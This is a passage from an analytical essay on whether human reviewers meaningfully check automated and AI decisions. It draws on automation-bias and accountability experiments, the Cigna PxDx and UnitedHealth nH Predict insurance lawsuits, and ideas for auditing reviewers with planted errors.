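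The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also made six recommendations that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. They did so even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

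Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then varied what participants were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Being accountable for other parts of the job didn't have that effect. An insurer that makes its doctor answer for clearing her queue by five o'clock is holding her accountable for something that won't help patients.

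Accountability also helped in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only when they were not held accountable.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier and her colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports less automation bias among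 people who saw themselves as accountable.

The researchers found the link among the pilots only when they went back over the data, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable makes a pilot careful. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to be careful. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signals that had never appeared. A reviewer who tells a tribunal that she checked everything may therefore be sincere but wrong, which is another reason for tribunals to want better evidence than her word.

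### Answering for the method or for the result

In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguish two kinds of accountability. Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they made a decision, while under outcome accountability they answer only for the result. These correspond to conduct-based and outcome-based consequences, though experiments usually impose no penalty beyond an awkward conversation.

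*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises the review and some of the experiments behind it. Accountability tends to help most when people learn about it before they decide and when they don't know their audience. In Tetlock's experiments in the 1980s, accountable people gave less weight to whatever information came first. They were also less likely to blame someone's character for behaviour that the situation explained. When they expected to defend an opinion to someone who disagreed, they either thought about it in a more complex way or shifted it.

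When people know what their audience wants, shifting towards it is the easier option, and reviewers usually know what their managers want. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A doctor whose employer bought an AI system to save money can guess which decisions her employer will like, so she may approve more drafts even if nobody ever blames her for an error.

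Much of the early work favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that emphasise its benefits, but also points out blind spots in that research. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020), an eye-tracking study, found that decisions about which projects to fund were better with a focus on process than with a focus on outcomes. One plausible reason is that people need a method if they will have to explain how they decided.

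Later studies suggest that the advantage of process accountability is narrower. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability consistently improved simple judgments, where each clue counts for or against an answer on its own. It had no such advantage for complex judgments, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) found no improvement even in a simple judgment task. Having to justify a judgment made people less confident in it, as Hoffmann and colleagues had reported in an earlier working paper.

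Looking for physiotherapy notes in a file is a simple judgment, but deciding whether a patient with an unusual history needs a back scan is complex, because the same symptom can matter a lot for one patient and hardly at all for another. If the 2011 result is right, making the doctor justify her method should help her look for the notes, but may only add paperwork to the decision about the scan.

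Forecasting produced the opposite result to the early experiments. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters held accountable for whether they were right became more accurate than those held accountable for how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters held accountable for both were also more accurate than those held accountable only for their reasoning. Process accountability did make people better at sharing what they knew. The earlier experiments had mostly used stable tasks in which luck played little part, so participants could learn a good method and stick to it.

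This result is a problem for claim 3, because being held accountable for outcomes evidently didn't make the forecasters careless. But a forecaster finds out after each question whether she was right. The insurance doctor hears about a wrong refusal only if somebody complains, so she learns much less from a penalty for bad outcomes.

### Telling people that they are responsible

The simplest way to make reviewers feel answerable is to tell them that they are. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tried this on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and participants had up to ten minutes to pick the best five. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it hadn't recognised an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by clicking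 through from the opening screen to the individual applicants.

Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that data-protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Another group instead read how the system produced its ratings and that similar systems had made errors.

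The first message made people feel more responsible. They scored 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for those given only the basic instructions. But they didn't check significantly more. In the first of two tasks, participants with the basic instructions opened an average of 8.3 pages of detailed information about applicants, those reminded of their responsibility opened 10.5, and those warned about errors opened 15.2.

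With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of the reminder. That effect could plausibly be anywhere from about four fewer pages to eight more, a range that includes the warning's effect of seven pages. Still, it would make sense for the warning to work better, because it gave people a reason to think they would find something, while the reminder was mainly about whose fault it would be if they didn't.

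Neither message led to better choices. All three groups picked more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. But people warned about errors rated their own decisions more highly than people given basic instructions did.

### When rejecting the AI takes more work

One draft's model included *r*, the burden that each rejection places on the doctor. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied this burden in an experiment with 2,784 people. For each of ten tables from company reports, participants saw a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and said whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

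People who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer, at 68% with typing and 66% without. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people reluctant to reject any figure, rather than worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

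That trade-off depends on how common errors are. Beck and colleagues scored people on seven tables, four of which contained an error. In the insurer's queue, where one draft in fifty is wrong, a general reluctance to reject would probably raise accuracy by preventing many false alarms. It would also let more of the wrong refusals through, and a manager who watched only the accuracy figure would miss this.

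The researchers also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. An average participant could expect to win only about 7.5p on top of a £1.95 fee, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of larger bonuses. Beck and colleagues also suspect that participants were already trying as hard as they could.

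Participants' attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their performance. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI and automation in a survey a week earlier. The sceptical ones missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. An insurer that wants its doctor to catch errors might therefore get better results by hiring someone sceptical of AI than by threatening someone enthusiastic about it.

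### Paying people to think for themselves

A reviewer can accept an answer that she could have improved on without being biased or lazy. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong, and working it out costs her λ in effort. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that she would be. Her expected payoffs are then:

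- Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β
- Work it out: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good whenever P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β). The last term is how much less accurate than the person the AI can be, given that accepting its answer takes no effort. If a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1p, this margin is one-sixth, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time therefore does better to accept an AI that is right 64% of the time.

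Adding a 6p penalty for wrong answers would halve the allowance. So in this model, penalizing bad outcomes makes people rely on the AI less, even though the penalty doesn't depend on how hard they tried. That agrees with Shavell and counts against claim 3. But the model leaves out the features that made blame backfire for the insurance doctor, such as the extra work of rejecting a draft and the trouble she gets into for a mistaken override.

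Holstein and colleagues tested rewards rather than penalties. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and showed them the AI's answer and its confidence each time. Participants chose either to accept the answer or to solve the image themselves. There were three payment schemes, all with the same maximum of £1.80:

| Scheme | Accepted the AI's answer | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Correct |
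|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for any correct answer | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it correctly | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it correctly when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer answers outright. But under the flat 3p bonus, many people chose to solve an image and then submitted the same answer the AI had given. Some of this was honest agreement, which also occurred without a bonus, but participants also told the researchers that they chose "solve" to collect the money even when they thought the AI was right.

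The paper concludes that the targeted bonus improved decisions and the flat one harmed them, but its data support this less well than they support the drop in acceptance. The differences in accuracy are about a percentage point, or a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, chance alone would often produce gaps that size, although they are highly significant in the paper's weighted tests. A larger gain, from 50% to 57%, appeared on images that people tend to classify better than the AI, which is where a bonus for thinking ought to help. That gain is encouraging but also uncertain. People offered the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and finished fewer images.

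### Losing money for a wrong answer

Unlike the experiments described so far, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) penalised participants for mistakes, though the amounts were tiny. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was almost never a sensible shortcut.

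In the first two experiments, with no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI: without → with stakes | Declined, AI: without → with stakes | Correct, AI: without → with stakes |
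|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| 3 (843 people), reminded of the stakes each time | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| 4 (853 people), AI advice shown automatically | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

The penalty depended only on outcomes, and it made people more careful, which is the opposite of what Claim 3 predicts. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake did so less often (in the third experiment, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3). They also gave more correct answers in all three experiments.

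Even so, the stakes had much less effect than the AI. In the fourth experiment, people with AI advice and money at stake got about four questions in five wrong. That cost them an average of roughly 6 cents a question, though they could have declined every question and lost nothing. They probably didn't realise they were losing, and a penalty gives people little reason to hold back if they feel sure they are right. In the second experiment, which measured confidence, access to the AI raised it from about 30 to 76 among people with no money at stake.

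The experiment is also only a partial test of claim 3, which is about whether the insurance doctor reads a file she has access to. Participants had no file to read, so they could only trust their own memory, trust the AI or decline.

These ten-cent losses are the closest these studies come to a real penalty. The flight simulations and the hiring study varied only what people believed they would have to explain, while Beck et al. and Holstein et al. varied small bonuses. No participant risked a job or a licence. Most of the experiments were also short, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

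None of the studies with AI compared a penalty that excuses careful reviewers with one that doesn't, which is the comparison most needed to test claim 3. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Participants could review AI drafts, each with a file attached, and lose money for every error they let through. Half of them would be excused from the loss if a log recorded that they had opened the right page of the file.

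### Feeling responsible with one button

If pilots who feel accountable do check more, it matters what makes people feel accountable. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone got into trouble, six actions appeared on the screen, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it labelled unsafe, leaving some people with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

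People who had only one action left felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and contributed less. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. People with one action didn't hold the AI's developer any more responsible than the others did, so part of the responsibility seems to have been assigned to no one.

The insurance doctor has two buttons, approve and override. On this evidence, she will feel responsible for what she approves. But if overriding means redoing the case by hand while 290 others wait, she may feel more like the participants who were offered only one action. Those participants could also reject the action, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was because rejecting it couldn't save the drone. They call an option like that a "pseudo-choice", and worry that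 designers will add such options to make it look as though a person is in charge.

The experiment didn't measure whether feeling less responsible made participants check less. Those who had only one action available decided faster and crashed less because the AI had already removed the wrong options. Kupfer and colleagues' participants felt more responsible but didn't clearly check more. Feeling responsible may be more a sign of careful reviewing than a cause of it.

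### Whether effort finds the error

Being careful helps only if the reviewer can recognise an error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of the figures that contained a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. For comparison, the insurance doctor needed to catch about 47% of errors for checking to be worth her while if she was blamed purely on outcomes.

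Medical training doesn't remove the difficulty. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial in which 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had help from an AI they believed was 96% accurate. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

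The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so the physicians caught 58% of those errors, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The physicians could have done better without the AI. Half of them had been asked to record their own answer before they saw the AI's, and those first answers didn't get significantly worse as the AI deteriorated. Many of these physicians then changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the last ten sounds, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap may be partly due to chance, but there was no sign that deciding first helped.

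Recording their own answer first didn't improve the physicians' decisions, though much the same routine made mock jurors more lenient towards the radiologist. A hospital that cites such a routine in its defence could therefore win more of its lawsuits without catching any more murmurs.

Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy may have led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the machine. They also suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who can track an AI's results over many patients and notice a decline that a single doctor would miss.

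The trial didn't vary any penalty, so it can't show whether physicians who feared one would have caught more errors. It does suggest that fear would have mixed results. On the first ten sounds, the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, while the physicians using it were right 81% of the time. Overriding it more often would probably have lowered their accuracy on those sounds and raised it on the last ten, and few of the physicians could tell which situation they were in.

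## Review in deployed systems: speed, override rates and who paid

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were refusing claims without opening the patient's file, whereas the physicians in the heart-sound trial listened to each recording before they answered. This is the closest real case to the insurance doctor, but the claims were for care patients had already received, and Cigna denies that any AI is involved.

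### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses that justify each one. When a bill arrives, software checks the diagnosis against the list. Cigna pays if it matches; otherwise the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer to decide claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors then signed the refusals electronically in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds.

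Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

Cigna reviewed claims this quickly mostly to save money. A medical refusal normally passes through a nurse and a doctor, and former executives said that processing one could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying small bills was cheaper, so Cigna often paid them without reading those files either. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system. Cigna officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which a proper review would have used up.

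The doctors' sign-off was superficial because the refusals were only worth making if nobody read the files, not because the doctors were tired. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases, and that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. This explanation does not involve fear of blame.

ProPublica's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the purpose of the test was to detect one. An outside reviewer eventually decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

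The override rate is unknown because, according to the former doctors, the totals in the company's spreadsheet include only refusals, not cases where a director looked at a mismatch and decided to pay anyway.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) responded that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of cheap procedures. In a fuller rebuttal, Cigna put the number at about 50 and said that 94% of the claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically and that the refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. According to Cigna, patients have already received the care, a doctor in its network should not bill them for it, and the doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected diagnosis. It added that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims, and that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. Cigna (2025) repeated in court that PxDx is not an "algorithm".

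PxDx compares two codes, so it is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna is right that it doesn't learn or predict anything. It is therefore evidence about how people sign off on a machine's output, not about the kinds of mistakes AI makes.

The 94% figure helps Cigna less than it appears to, because it covers claims the software paid without involving a doctor and doesn't measure how well doctors reviewed the rest. If that rate held during the two months in ProPublica's records, about five million claims went through the system, and doctors saw only the 6% that the software had already marked for refusal. Cigna says that medical directors review the mismatches, which is hard to reconcile with 1.2 seconds each. It did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the doctors' totals.

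A refusal can still be correct when no doctor has read the file. *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, a commentary in the trade publication RACmonitor, objects to the choice of van Terheyden's case, although its author has little doubt that Cigna and every other insurer refuse claims they ought to pay. Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnoses as grounds for a vitamin D test and cites research finding that testing other patients doesn't improve treatment. If the list is medically sound and the claims are coded correctly, a doctor who read every file would refuse most of the same claims.

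### Pushing the button

In July 2023, patients sued two Cigna companies but none of the doctors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) partly favored Cigna. Three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after, lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had refused their bills through a different process. The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits.

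The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since the patients' own complaint described doctors refusing the claims. In the same order, the judge held that Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also considered the California law that reserves such refusals for licensed professionals, and found that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not have been overseeing the algorithm.

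At that stage a judge must assume most of the patients' allegations are true, so no court has yet found that Cigna's doctors behaved this way. But if the ruling stands, a worthless review does not protect the insurer.

According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and its witnesses were giving evidence for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. Arguments over whether the patients can sue as a class were scheduled to extend into 2027.

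ProPublica named three of the doctors and published their totals, a real consequence for their reputations. It reported no discipline of any reviewer by Cigna or a licensing board. Cigna gave the medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

### The doctor who took too long

Cigna threatened to dismiss one medical director, Debby Day, for working slowly (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). Day reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for refusal or were unsure about. Her job was almost exactly that of the insurance doctor, except that the drafts came from people instead of software.

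Day read the medical records, looked up studies and found mistakes. One nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient with a hip injury. Another had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's, which Day thought would certainly have led to a refusal.

Cigna allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval of treatment on its dashboard for early 2022. The reporters found that they could reproduce 87% of the doctors' scores by multiplying the number of cases by the minutes allotted to each, then dividing by the minutes worked. By that formula, a doctor who spends eight hours on four-minute cases has to finish 120 to score 100%. If she takes twenty minutes over each, as the insurance doctor did at eleven o'clock, she finishes 24 and scores 20%.

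In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a plan that required her to raise her score to at least 70%, and warned she could lose her job if she failed. At 70%, the same eight-hour day allows a little under six minutes per case. She refused to change how she worked, took several months of leave while suffering from depression, and retired in 2022.

Cigna disputes much of this. It called Day a "disgruntled former employee", said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, and denied that doctors' pay depended on refusals or on the time they took. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager had told her that case volume was a factor in pay rises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna first said that it did not use the dashboard to evaluate individual doctors, then said that managers might use it to discuss a doctor whose figures differed greatly from those of colleagues.

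The two sides also disagree about which decision is quicker. Day and another former director said that accepting a nurse's refusal took the least time, because the nurse had already written the explanation and the doctor could paste it in. They said people at Cigna called this "click and close". Cigna said it did not know of the phrase and replied that approving everything would be far faster, because a refusal requires a deeper review, a letter and perhaps a telephone call. Both could be right, because Cigna is describing a refusal that the doctor reviews properly, while Day is describing one where the doctor copies the nurse's explanation.

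Day's case supports claim 3's conclusion that reviewers do better by approving a draft than by scrutinising it, but not the claim's reason. She wasn't in trouble for errors. When she asked her superiors how often appeals overturned the directors' decisions, nobody would tell her. An employer that punished reviewers for bad outcomes would have needed that figure. Her case also contradicts claim 2, because the quality of her review greatly affected what happened to her, and reviewing carefully left her worse off.

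This is one doctor's account. Emails, a recorded call and the dashboards support parts of it, and two other former directors agreed that the dashboards rewarded speed.

### Departing from the forecast

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, contains a more direct allegation about overriding nH Predict, software that forecasts how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with a database of six million others. A subsidiary, naviHealth, uses it for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide the public health insurance for older Americans.

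The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the length nH Predict had forecast. It also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecast, even when a patient needed more care. The complaint relies on reporting by the health news outlet STAT and on the patients' "information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for claims they expect to prove later.

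On a twenty-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. Nobody could time each nursing home stay that precisely, so a target like this presumably applied to an average over many patients. An average leaves some room for exceptions, but an employee who grants one patient an extra week has to cut a total of one week from other patients' stays.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, most of them nurses or therapists, work with patients and facilities. A coordinator may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. The company describes nH Predict as a planning tool and denies using it to refuse care.

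Even if this is accurate, pressure on the coordinators could matter. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it without a doctor reviewing the case. One who is afraid of missing a target can pass the case on instead, and the patient may then be refused. The medical director could be conscientious and still see cases that coordinators would have approved themselves if they had felt free to.

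The complaint alleges that employees were disciplined for going against a recommendation even when they turned out to be right. That is harsher than the extra penalty McLaughlin and Spiess modelled, which applies to people who go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. If the allegation is true, it would be strong evidence that employees were better off agreeing than checking. Like Day's case, it wouldn't involve any blame for the machine's errors.

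The evidence to settle this probably exists. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for these patients in July 2019, so the records should allow a before-and-after comparison. If managers started disciplining coordinators for long stays only once the forecasts arrived, the change would be hard to explain without the forecasts. The court refused a broader request for the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee.

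The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The software may not account for the whole increase, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and a higher refusal rate doesn't show which refusals were wrong.

The complaint's best-known number, a 90% error rate, has a similar problem. To support it, the patients say that over 90% of appealed refusals are reversed and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The 0.2% comes from a study of a different kind of plan, the ones sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. If both figures are right, patients would appeal about 20 of every 10,000 refusals, and about 18 would be reversed as wrong. Nearly all of the other 9,980 could be right, or nearly all could be wrong, because patients with strong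 cases are more likely to appeal but many of them are too ill to try.

Only a contract claim remains in the lawsuit. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the patients say that software made them. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota postponed the deadlines (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the two sides were arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year late.

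### Whom the patients sued

In both lawsuits the patients sued the companies and named no reviewer, so they aren't asking the doctors who signed hundreds of thousands of refusals to pay damages. The nH Predict complaint lists fifty "Does", placeholders for people the patients might identify later, but it doesn't say that any of them reviewed claims. Both cases count against claim 1, at least for civil liability.

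An older case that didn't involve AI reached a verdict. In another investigation, ProPublica reports that three medical directors at the insurer Aetna turned down proton beam therapy for Orrana Cunningham, who had a rare cancer at the base of her skull. Her doctor testified that one director had conceded by phone that the treatment might be safe for her, but said he could do nothing because it didn't comply with Aetna's guideline. The director testified that he couldn't remember the details of the call. Cunningham died in 2015. Her family sued Aetna, and in 2018 a jury awarded them $25.6 million. The parties settled confidentially in 2021, while Aetna was appealing.

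Aetna's doctors sat in the front row during the closing arguments while the company's lawyer said that Aetna was proud of them. Aetna could have tried to blame them, but defending them made sense as a legal strategy, because an insurer that blames its own medical director admits that the refusal was wrong and still has to pay.

These are all insurance cases, in which the patient's contract is with the company and the company has the money. A doctor who treats a patient is much easier to sue, so the pattern is weak evidence about the liability sink. It also covers only one of the four kinds of consequence, and reviewers faced others. Cigna's doctors were named in the news, and Day nearly lost her job.

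### The summer reading list

Individuals do sometimes take the blame for an AI's mistakes. In one well-known case, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement in May 2025 that recommended fifteen books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had produced the list with AI and hadn't checked it. The supplement came from King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* had also carried it.

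The writer said the fault was entirely his. King Features announced that he had broken its policy against using AI to create content, and stopped working with him. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither produced nor approved the supplement.

This fits claim 1 rather well. At least two organisations handled the list before readers saw it, and anyone at either could have found the problem by searching for a few of the titles, but the freelancer was the one who lost work. A written AI policy helped the organisation show that an individual was at fault, as it did for the law firms that escaped sanctions.

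His case doesn't support claim 2, because he hadn't done any checking. He had also used the AI himself, so he is more like the lawyers who drafted their own briefs with ChatGPT than like a doctor who receives drafts from her employer's system.

The contrast with Cigna suggests that whether reviewers get the blame may depend partly on whether they followed the company's rules. King Features could say that the writer had broken its rules, but Cigna's doctors were using PxDx as the company had built it, so the company could hardly blame them without also faulting the system.

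### Judges with something to point to

Agreeing with a machine can also protect people from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright found evidence of this among bail judges in Kentucky.

A bail judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial and whether the defendant has to put up money first. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the public learns which judge released them, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. Kentucky also elects its judges, which gives them another reason to be cautious.

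In 2011, a new Kentucky law attached a recommendation of release without money bail to the state's low and moderate risk scores for defendants, but not to high scores. Defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk are much like those just above it, so a judge who considered only risk would treat them similarly. Albright compared how decisions changed on the two sides of the line to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. For these borderline defendants, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%.

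Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who followed it in releasing someone could point to it if the release went badly. The result fits that explanation, but the data record judges' decisions, not their reasons. Judges may also have deferred to the recommendation as expert advice, or taken it as a signal from the legislature to be more lenient.

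In Ozer and colleagues' experiments, however, participants gave a judge no credit for having followed an algorithm. Following one may protect judges from blame less than they think. Their belief that it protects them would still affect their decisions, since a judge has to act on what she expects voters and newspapers to say.

If Albright is right, claim 3 can be true where claim 1 is false. The judges approve the algorithm's output more readily because they believe they won't bear the consequences of its errors. That should worry anyone who wants to solve liability absorption by protecting every reviewer who follows the machine. In Kentucky, however, this protection may have done some good. If fear of headlines had been making judges too harsh, a recommendation that offset the fear could have led to better decisions.

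### What an approval rate cannot show

A high approval rate alone can't establish whether reviewers are rubber-stamping or the system works, although people who suspect rubber-stamping often cite it and companies cite it as proof of success. Suppose that 20 of the insurance doctor's next 1,000 drafts are wrong. If she reads everything and rejects exactly those 20, her approval rate is 98%. A colleague who reads nothing but rejects 20 drafts at random to look busy has the same approval rate, with a less than even chance of catching even one of the wrong drafts.

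Speed is more informative, at least at the extremes. At 1.2 seconds a claim, Cigna's doctors can't have been checking the patients' records. But only an audit of a random sample, including claims that nobody appealed, could show whether the refusals were wrong. Cigna's rebuttal gives no error rate from such an audit.

An organisation can measure the reviewer separately from the system by planting errors. Airport security does this routinely, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The insurer could add 50 drafts that it knows to be wrong to the doctor's queue over a month, and intercept any she approves so that none reaches a patient. At 300 drafts a day, she would see about 6,000 that month, so less than 1% would be planted.

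Her colleague who rejects at random would catch about one of the 50. A doctor with the weak check from the incentive model, which finds 30% of errors, would catch about 15. That difference is easily large enough to tell the two apart, but a sample of 50 is too small to rank doctors against each other, because someone who catches 15 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

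The result also depends on which errors the insurer plants. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, which was in effect a planted-error test, people caught most of the wrong digits but fewer than a third of the mistakes that required them to understand the rules. An insurer that planted only obvious errors would get a misleadingly high score and learn very little about the errors that hurt patients. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, or check more carefully for a while because they know they are being tested.

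Planting errors in the files a doctor reviews could help her as well as her employer. A record of catching 45 out of 50 wouldn't prove that she had read a particular file carefully, but it would be much better evidence of how she works than the word "approved".
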